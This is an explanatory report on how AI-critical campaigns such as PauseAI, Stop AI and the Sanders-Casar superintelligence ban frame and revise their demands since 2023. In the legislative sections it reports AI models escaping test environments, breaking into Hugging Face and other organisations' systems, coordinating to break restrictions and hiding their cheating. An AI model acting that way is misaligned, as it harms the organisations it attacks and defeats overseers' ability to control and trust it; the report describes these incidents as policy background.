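# How movements critical of AI choose, narrow and widen their demands

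## Who campaigns against AI development, and what counts as a demand?

Campaigns against the development of artificial intelligence (AI) try to get governments, companies or other bodies to slow, restrict or stop some part of it. Most began after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Campaigners have since asked for transparency laws, protections at work, a halt to building data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs), an international treaty, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. The same group may ask for different things in different years. Tracking those changes requires knowing who is asking and defining "asking" more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

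### The campaigners

Some groups fear that AI will cause human extinction. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the best known of them, PauseAI, in 2023. Two of its own people, da Rui and Fournes, say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it now has a presence in more than 15 countries and ran its first three years on under $600,000. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. Stop AI formed because its founders wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI did not. "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. ControlAI lobbies and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes its main achievement as a statement on extinction risk that British MPs and Lords signed.

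Unions and artists mostly object to what AI is already doing to their work. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running log by academics, records that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike early in 2026, partly over AI, and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted 99% in favour of refusing digital scanning on set, because they worried AI systems would use the scans.

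Residents who oppose data centres usually object to one particular building, and their complaints concern land, the environment and secrecy. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI, includes a case from Peculiar, Missouri, where non-disclosure agreements kept elected representatives from telling residents the details of a planned project.

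Civil-rights and climate groups often treat AI as a new instance of a problem they already campaign on, such as police surveillance or fossil-fuel emissions. Different kinds of groups also campaign together. The climate group Extinction Rebellion marched on Downing Street on 5 December 2026 with Pull the Plug, a newer British campaign that wants citizens' assemblies to have a say in how AI is governed. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, an American protest on 20 October 2026, included the Sunrise Movement (climate), Women's March, National Nurses United and Evitable, a group that an AI researcher launched to organise the public around society-wide risks from AI.

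### The label "anti-AI"

Journalists and opponents often call all of these people "anti-AI". When Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published a guide to the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI commented that the label "misrepresents what we stand for" and asked for a different title. Another commenter called the group "anti-AGI", meaning opposed to artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people in all areas. The editors then updated the article to clarify that not all the groups opposed every form of AI.

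The objection is partly about accuracy. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal, and most of its members regard themselves as techno-optimists. The objection is also tactical. In a table of ways their movement could fail, da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding", meaning that the public comes to see PauseAI as hostile to progress. They propose keeping an explicit distance from "general anti-AI sentiment". The distinction became more important in April 2026, after a man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Goldman's report against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

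The label "anti-AI" can be a smear, but sympathizers use it too. The academics who keep the log of protests, for example, write cheerfully of "good anti-AI memes". PauseAI's supporters also have more varied concerns than its message suggests. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on LessWrong under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, and saw a real risk of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle". This is one volunteer's guess about one country, but if it is roughly right, "anti-AI" fairly describes why many people join PauseAI, even though it misdescribes what the group asks for.

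Opponents sometimes treat the groups differently. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks an "anti-AI coalition" for surveying the public to find whatever message works, but it expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction.

### Grievance, slogan, demand, legislative ask

*Hardship to grievance*, from the organisers' handbook Beautiful Trouble, defines a grievance as shared suffering that has an outside cause and that one remedy could relieve for everyone. A household's higher electricity bill is a hardship, and it becomes a grievance once the neighbours agree that a new data centre is driving up everyone's bill and that its owner could pay the difference. The handbook's own example is Gandhi's Salt March, which recast the high price of salt as the result of a tax that the British had no right to levy.

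A slogan can spread a grievance widely without containing a specific demand. "Freeze AI Now", the slogan of the October walkout, does not by itself specify who should freeze what, or until when.

Social scientists who code newspaper reports of protest have a grammar for demands. The University of Geneva's *EURISLAM Codebook*, which concerns public debate about Islam in Europe, breaks a political claim into five parts: who makes it, by what action, at whom, what should happen, and to whom. Its model sentence is "John asks Jim to give the book to Peter". In the same form, PauseAI asks governments, through rallies and letters, to agree a treaty that stops companies from training more powerful general-purpose systems. The codebook also excludes states of mind, so a poll in which most people dislike data centres does not count as a claim until somebody uses the result to press for something.

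Coders also count criticism and opinion as claims, which is why a related codebook from the University of Geneva says claims are "not equivalent to political demands". Pi and colleagues applied a stricter standard. From 87 candidate cases, they kept only those in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable institutions, which excluded manifestos and scholarly critiques but not the 2023 pause letter. This report uses "demand" in a similar sense, to mean a change that a campaign asks a named government, company or other body to make.

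A legislative ask is a demand precise enough to write into a bill. "Stop training the most dangerous systems" is a demand if someone puts it to a parliament. To make it a legislative ask, the campaign has to say how an official would recognise such a system, who would check, and what would happen to a company that kept training one.

None of these is the same as a campaign's goal. Da Rui and Fournes say unusually plainly that PauseAI's goal is to prevent catastrophe, that the pause is "an instrument", and that they would back a better one if it appeared. So a group can change its demand without changing its goal, and outsiders who see only the new demand may take it for a retreat or a radical turn.

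### Organisations, coalitions and movements

It also matters whether a demand comes from a movement, a coalition or a single organisation. Diani and Bison (2004), in *Organizations, coalitions, and movements*, studied networks of voluntary groups working on ethnic minority, environmental and social exclusion issues in two British cities. They reserve "movement" for dense informal networks of many actors who share an identity and are engaged in a conflict. In a coalition, separate groups ally for a specific goal without much shared identity. In an organisation, action centres on one body and its members.

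By this test, much of what calls itself a movement against AI is not one. PauseAI says it is building a movement, but it does so through a charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence that the central organisation can revoke, which looks more like a large organisation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has signatures from PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. These groups can agree on a text, but it would be surprising if they thought of themselves as one "we". A movement in Diani and Bison's sense may be forming where the same people keep meeting at the same marches, but a list of signatories is not evidence of that.

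### Breadth, strength and target

Demands differ in breadth, which is how many issues they cover, and in strength, which is how much change they would require. Strength ranges from disclosure rules, through rules on use and temporary halts, to a permanent ban. Breadth and strength can vary independently, as five real demands show. The single scale people tend to use, from moderate to radical, therefore leaves out too much.

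| Campaign | Demand | Breadth | Strength | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York nurses, 2026 | AI safeguards in hospital contracts | One issue | Rules on use | Employers |
| Google employees, from 2021 | Withdrawal from Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government | One contract | Complete withdrawal | Their own company |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4, with a list of new rules | Several issues | Temporary halt | AI laboratories, then governments |
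| PauseAI, 2026 | Halt to frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | One issue | Halt with no end date | Governments |
| Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, 2026 | AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion | Several issues | Rules and a halt | UK government |

The placings in the table are judgements. Someone could count "AI regulation" as one issue or as twenty, and the Google employees' demand was total only for a single contract. But the table is accurate enough to show that the narrowest demands include both a mild one and an uncompromising one.

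PauseAI took its name and central idea from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, but it asks for far more on fewer issues. Calling this change a move towards "focus" or towards "extremism" therefore describes only half of it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute asks for six months without training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and denies wanting a ban on all AI research. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm, among other things. PauseAI left these requests aside because, in da Rui and Fournes's words, a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". It also replaced the six months with a condition. It now wants a global halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, "until we know how to do it safely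 and under democratic control".

A campaign can also change the target of a demand, meaning the body it asks to act, without changing the demand's content. The target may differ from the body whose conduct would change. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the December march in London, but the marchers were taking their case to the prime minister. PauseAI also mostly addresses governments, reasoning that a pause by one company or country alone would not solve the problem for long. But its British chapter has written an open letter, signed by 60 policymakers, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The QuitGPT campaign asks customers to boycott ChatGPT, which puts pressure on OpenAI through sales without needing a legislature to act.

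Changing the target of a campaign can determine whether anyone is able to grant its demand. Protests by Google's staff helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. A similar group later made much the same demand over Nimbus, but those protests failed. Pi and colleagues point to a clause in the Nimbus contract that prevents Google from withdrawing its services.

### What "AI" refers to

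Every demand in the table has to target something, and the term "AI" identifies that target poorly. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) starts from what protesters write and carry. The protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

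Luccioni and LaCroix separate three problems with the word "AI". Referential indeterminacy means that the word doesn't refer to a single class of things, so a speaker can switch between a computing method, an app, a building and an imagined future machine without noticing. Conceptual indeterminacy means that nobody has an agreed test for what qualifies as AI. Ontological indeterminacy is more fundamental, since the things we call AI may have no common nature beyond their history and marketing. One can accept any of these without the others. Referential indeterminacy causes the most trouble for protesters, because a complaint that is true of one system may be false of another.

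Companies can also exploit the vagueness of the term "AI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI", even though this will mean burning more fossil fuel for some years. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate work are mostly small predictive ones, while the data centre boom serves large language models, which need orders of magnitude more energy.

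Luccioni and LaCroix also argue, more provocatively, that vague protest helps the industry. If protesters treat AI as one autonomous thing that threatens everybody, they agree with the companies' own picture of their product as uniquely powerful, which is good for the share price, and they draw attention away from the managers who made particular decisions. PauseAI addresses part of this in its FAQ. It points out that scientists and activists were warning of extinction long before the companies were, and that OpenAI first published on the subject as a company on 22 May 2023, three weeks after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about it. It adds that companies would rather customers did not worry. The chronology is a fair answer to the suspicion that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they get nothing out of it now. Luccioni and LaCroix argue from concepts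 and examples, and do not measure whether protest has ever raised a company's value.

They also argue that policy to govern "AI" must fail if the word names no unified class of technologies, but their examples support a weaker claim. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled partly because its drafters left "high-impact systems" for later regulations to define. But they also cite laws that name a particular use, such as a British law on models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on discrimination in hiring. A campaign can also specify which systems, buildings or uses it means, as PauseAI does when it singles out the largest general-purpose models.

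Even then, "largest" has to be defined by a number. A 2023 US executive order required reporting for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Luccioni and LaCroix judge that the order was out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

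## How does a fear become a specific legislative ask?

The fear that people will lose control of AI does not by itself determine which law a movement asks for. It led the Future of Life Institute to ask for a six-month pause in March 2023 and then for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Much the same fear is behind the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026. The bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

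### What shapes the choice

The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, drawing on the peace movement, argued in 1988 that to persuade people, a movement has to diagnose the problem, including who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. The third task is necessary because someone can accept the diagnosis and the remedy and still do nothing.

The cause a movement blames for a danger rules out some remedies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, blamed a race between laboratories. One company's promise to slow down would not end a race, so the institute asked all the laboratories to stop together. Its call to act mostly reassured readers that stopping was possible: "Society has hit pause on other technologies", and "We can do so here."

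In their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders and Casar promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". If part of the problem is that a few rich owners answer to nobody, a temporary halt would not fix that, and a new cabinet department and a power to dissolve companies make more sense.

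Framing theory explains demands after the fact better than it predicts them. Benford himself complained in 1997 that researchers tended to start with movements that had already mobilised people and work backwards to their frames. For instance, diagnosing the problem as a race would support a treaty or a tax on computing about as well as a pause.

Political scientists look at political opportunity, the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to get something from it. Peter Eisinger studied protest in 43 American cities in 1968 and found that it was most common where local government was partly open to outsiders. To these features, later researchers added splits among the powerful and the presence of influential allies.

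In September 2026, President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight of AI, which put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders had just attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. But Republicans controlled Congress, and they had struggled to agree on much milder rules. A campaigner could see this situation as a reason to ask for a lot or for very little. William Gamson and David Meyer warned in 1996 that the concept of "political opportunity" risked becoming a sponge that soaks up everything around a movement, and here it seems able to explain either choice.

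The legislative sponsors' own interests narrow the demand further. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) quotes Sanders as saying of the ban, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now". Dahlkamp and Brugger recall in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had earlier urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against billionaires. Congressional staff use the term "messaging bill" for a bill that shows where its sponsors stand but has little chance of passing. If the ban is one, softening it would gain the sponsors nothing, because the mild version would fail too and fewer people would notice. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, though, and Casar has since talked about what could win Republican votes.

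John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed Washington officials for a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda, argued that a shock opens a brief window in which politicians reach for proposals that somebody has already prepared. The 2023 letter came out a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. A run of security failures prompted the 2026 bill. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its Claude models into other organisations' real systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test.

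There were also existing proposals to draw on. In March 2026 Sanders had drafted a moratorium on new data centres, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), whose findings quote the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement. His September bill combines a pause like the one in the letter with a prohibition like the one in the statement.

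But the same trigger can lead to different asks. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, with the same incidents in the news, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Their bill would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Companies could ignore the guidelines, as the progressive news site Common Dreams points out.

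### The six elements of an ask

A campaign that wants a law has to decide six things: what the law restricts, at what threshold the restriction applies, who must act, how long the restriction lasts, what ends it, and how it is enforced. If the drafters leave one of these out, an official or a judge will decide it later, perhaps in a way the campaign opposes.

It is easy to confuse how long a halt lasts with what ends it. A six-month halt ends after six months even if nobody has made AI safer, while a halt "until it is safe" could last a week or forever, depending on who decides what counts as safe.

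The table compares the three texts. Its entries for the Act mostly follow Stan's (2026) account of the bill and its official summary in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The entry on the power to dissolve companies comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September.

| Element | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 |
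|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training more powerful models | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence, systems with a "precursor" trait, and work on advanced AI |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4" | None in the statement itself | Ban: beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity. Pause: 10<sup>25</sup> training operations |
| Who must act | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Nobody named | Every person and company in the US, under a new federal department |
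| How long it lasts | At least six months | Until two conditions hold | Ban: permanently. Pause: until the department is ready |
| What ends it | The calendar | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Ban: only a new law. Pause: full staffing and clear rules |
| How someone enforces it | No penalty | No penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies |

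The proposed restrictions became much longer and their enforcement much stricter. The letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause and threatened them only with a government moratorium, while the bill's sponsors want a permanent prohibition backed by criminal law.

Between 2023 and 2025, the institute moved to asking for a much longer halt to a much narrower and more distant range of AI development. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next big training run at OpenAI and its competitors if they had complied. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, so a company that thought itself years away from building any could have carried on as before. The bill then restored the nearer target by adding a pause on advanced AI to the ban on superintelligence.

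One signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is more conditional, because the prohibition is "not lifted before" the two conditions hold. That makes it a moratorium, which is what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it.

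The 30-word statement is least specific about who must act, since it does not specify which government or body should impose the prohibition. By this report's definition, it is closer to a slogan than a demand, although it became a demand each time somebody took it to a parliament.

Leaving out the details probably helped the statement spread. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right, who would probably not agree on a penalty or an enforcement agency. The 2023 letter had also relied on leaving room for disagreement. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent", the Future of Life Institute wrote two days after most newspapers had covered the letter. Critics still complained about the missing detail. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about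 where we need the pause", and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

Drafters have had the most trouble with the threshold. "More powerful than GPT-4" has no unit, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, and the bill does this for its pause. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which is slightly above the bill's threshold. The sponsors have therefore set the threshold for the pause in nearly the same place as the letter did three and a half years earlier, although models have advanced enormously since then. A 2025 bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, summarised by Congress Docket, sets a threshold for advanced AI ten times higher than this bill's.

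A threshold like this can at least be checked, but it measures the effort that goes into training a system and is a poor measure of danger. As engineers learn to train systems more efficiently, increasingly capable ones will fall below any fixed threshold.

The pause ends when the new department has its staff and its rules, which anyone can verify. Oddly, nobody has to find that AI has become safe. A president who disliked the department could unintentionally prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, or end it by quickly filling them with people who wanted light rules.

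### Could the ban catch systems that already exist?

The bill's definition of superintelligence has changed since the first announcement. In the outline of 3 September, Sanders and Casar included any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The outline would therefore have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by calling it superintelligence, a term that normally means something well beyond AGI.

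Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the same day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the outline described a product already on sale. Even if he was exaggerating, a prosecutor could have quoted the remark.

Sanders's public post that day used a much narrower definition than the sponsors' outline: "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond our control. This is closer to the definition in the note accompanying the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

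The text they unveiled on 23 September seems to drop the word "match". Stan describes a system that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti uses "exceeds", as does Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This narrows the definition, because a system that only equals people would no longer qualify. It still leaves open which humans a system must outperform. The best current models probably outperform the average adult on most tasks that involve only reading, writing, calculating or programming, but outperforming the best specialist in most fields is much harder. Someone would also have to list the "domains" before anyone could tell whether a system outperforms humans in most of them.

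The other half of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory can test for that directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to design weapons.

The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated the problem, because they also listed those smaller abilities. The list is the part of the bill that most clearly reaches existing AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate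 or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Reason then cites the sponsors' own publicity against them. In September the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are listed traits, so if both statements are true, the leading laboratories already have banned systems. The magazine also cites outside evidence from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

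The incidents behind the bill suggest the same conclusion. According to Axios, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so it would be hard to argue that they lacked the capacity to deceive humans.

A defender of the bill could reply that a court will interpret the statute, not the press release, and might take "automate the process" of AI research to mean all of it, from the first idea to the finished model. Stan also presents self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban. And the outline of 3 September would have had the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so companies were apparently expected to repair some systems and keep them. These replies weaken Reason's argument but don't defeat it. The words "could lead to" can be read very broadly, and by Reason's reading the criminal penalties cover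 recklessness as well as intent. With a 20-year sentence possible, a company lawyer would not rely on the generous interpretation.

If the strict reading is right, the ban on precursor traits is stronger than the pause. The pause would temporarily stop work on large models, while the ban would make it a crime to keep some large models that companies already run.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

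Sanders and Casar argue mainly from the industry's own words. Their press release quotes what three companies said they would do if their technology outran their ability to make it safe. Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development", and Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment. The sponsors say the companies did none of this after the summer's incidents. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar told reporters that trusting firms to act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

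Some of the industry's employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally.

The pledges are good evidence that companies once accepted the principle of stopping. They are weaker support for this bill, because each company had reserved the right to decide when to stop, and none had promised a permanent halt.

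The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy, opposed a ban on superintelligence before the bill existed. Its paper *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) said that proposals for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence", and that today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". It argued that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind, and it preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. The claim about autonomous threats looks much weaker now, because by the following summer models had broken into several organisations' computers without anyone instructing them to. But the two-week delay at OpenAI is also a decent argument for the monitoring that ITIF wanted, and it does not by itself show that a ban is necessary.

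ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Castro says a ban therefore makes no sense at a time when politicians talk constantly about affordability. Casar has answered that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. His answer holds for small, specialised systems but is weaker for large general-purpose models, because a pause starting at 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover the "more capable" systems Castro has in mind. The two sides disagree about how much of the medical benefit depends on those models, and neither has given an estimate.

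Opposition also came from people who share the sponsors' fears. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 letter, accepts that a pause lasting years may be necessary and has told the Senate that the country needs an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he calls a permanent, unilateral ban "too broad" and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people and neglect present harms for hypothetical ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

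Marcus objects mainly to a ban with no way to lift it. He recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies build systems beyond today's frontier "only if and when their developers can demonstrate with high assurance" to an independent authority that they have enough control over those systems. Under this wording, the authority would judge safety and the company would have to prove it, neither of which the 2025 statement specified. Companies would also gain something from safety research, which they would not under a permanent ban. But the rule would depend on whether the authority could refuse a powerful applicant.

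The complaint that the ban is unilateral is only partly fair. The sponsors want the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent. But the domestic pause would start at once, without waiting for China. Casar acknowledges that people inside and outside the tech industry have objected to that order.

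### Where the bill stands

Most of these people first reacted to the bill before Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk wrongly reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September. The press release from that day calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios noted the same day that the full text was not yet public. The bill still had no number when it was introduced. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate, and Reason links to the official printing.

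From the start, Cappelletti judged the bill unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar was already calling for something smaller, a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly designs a better successor. He thought it might attract Republicans. It would apply "until we have better control on the situation", replacing the permanent ban with a conditional one, much as Marcus had asked. It would be no easier to draft, since the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in S. 5493, which does not define it.

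## How have the main groups' demands changed since 2023?

Casar began moving from a permanent ban to a conditional one within two months of introducing his bill. A legislator who needs Republican votes has an obvious reason to do that. Campaign groups have no legislative deadline, but sociologists have argued for over a century about whether they still moderate their demands as they get older and larger.

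### Two theories

Robert Michels studied the German Social Democrats, the largest socialist party of the time, for *Political Parties* (1911). He argued that a mass organisation needs full-time officials, who become hard to replace because they acquire knowledge and contacts that ordinary members lack. The officials also come to depend on the organisation for their income and standing, so they avoid risks that might destroy it. Michels thought the party eventually puts its own survival first and expresses its revolutionary aims mainly in speeches.

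Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966) that this can happen but doesn't have to. They separated rule by a few from conservative goals, which Michels had linked. If the few are more radical than the members, their control can move the organisation towards stronger demands. Zald and Ash also expected groups that require more of their members to split more often, and goals to change in response to outside events, such as a shift in public sympathy or in the chance of winning.

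AI campaigns give both theories a short test, since none of the groups is much more than three years old in its present role.

### PauseAI

After the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, called the governments' joint declaration a small first step and argued for "binding international treaties". PauseAI still wants such a treaty, but it has rewritten the details several times.

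In its proposal of 9 October, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and new releases. A system would count as too powerful if it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. To slow companies down indirectly, PauseAI also proposed banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable when someone commits a crime with their system. For the longer term, it went well beyond a pause by suggesting limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on making faster chips.

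Four months later, in the version of 4 February, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the headline and called for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". Instead of comparing models with GPT-4, the group set the threshold at a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold hardly changed.

PauseAI did change how it wanted to reach a treaty. It had lost patience with summits because three of them had produced nothing legally binding. It now wanted a faster process that no single country could veto, but it also wanted all countries to support the result and did not explain how to get both.

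The pause PauseAI demands is temporary only if research finds a way to control such systems. In both versions, PauseAI says that this problem may have no solution, and that in that case nobody should ever train the systems.

By April, PauseAI (2026) had named the international agency the AI Safety Agency and added a veto to its proposal. A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even after the agency had found it safe, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it. PauseAI's British chapter explains that this would give bargaining power to countries that fear missing out on the benefits. The programme had started as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and it now also covered who would control the technology afterwards.

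PauseAI's demand also became stronger without any rewriting. When the group started in May 2023, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have stopped companies from going much beyond a single known model. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that limit, so keeping the same number meant asking companies to give up a growing part of their business.

PauseAI's immediate requests have moved in the opposite direction. At a march in London in February 2026, it demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle", which meant saying they would pause if every other company and country did too, with independent auditors checking. PauseAI (2026) presented this as the first step towards binding international regulation.

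A statement by a few executives is a much smaller demand than a treaty between nearly 200 states, but it does not reflect a change in PauseAI's theory. *Theory of Change* had already said that the group did not expect any single company or country to pause, since each would lose too much by going first. Under that assumption, a conditional promise is about the most one could ask of a company.

The British chapter has also taken up demands that Parliament could plausibly grant. By the spring of 2026 it was campaigning for a law on AI liability, which it considered the most useful legislation Britain could realistically pass soon. It was also proposing an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would ensure the government's AI Security Institute was told about attacks that use AI in new ways. Liability was already on the 2024 list of secondary measures, and the chapter gave it higher priority.

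PauseAI has broadened its arguments more than its demand. Its *AI not just coming for your job* begins with unemployment, moves on to loss of control and extinction, and ends by asking for the same pause. The British chapter says openly that it talks about jobs because many people find losing theirs easier to imagine than the end of humanity. It considers job loss important in itself and also a way to lead people to worry about extinction.

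### How the split over breaking the law produced Stop AI

PauseAI lost some of its most committed members because it refused to break the law. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer, its leaders would not let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter carry out illegal direct action, and the two then founded Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025 police arrested three of the new group's protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

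PauseAI and Stop AI quarrelled over tactics, but they also disagree about whether anyone can ever make the technology safe. PauseAI thinks researchers might succeed. Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. It wants a new federal agency staffed only by people who believe such a system is impossible to control.

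Stop AI's belief that no safety test could ever be good enough makes illegal protest easier to justify. It leaves little to negotiate with the companies, so the group has no useful relationship to lose by blocking their doors. Stop AI wrote that criminal records would not matter "if we're all dead". PauseAI needs ministers and officials to negotiate a treaty, and its British chapter deliberately keeps a measured tone to attract people who have never protested before. Arrests would put both official support and recruitment at risk. Each group's tactics therefore fit its demand, although it is unclear from the sources whether the tactics or the demand came first.

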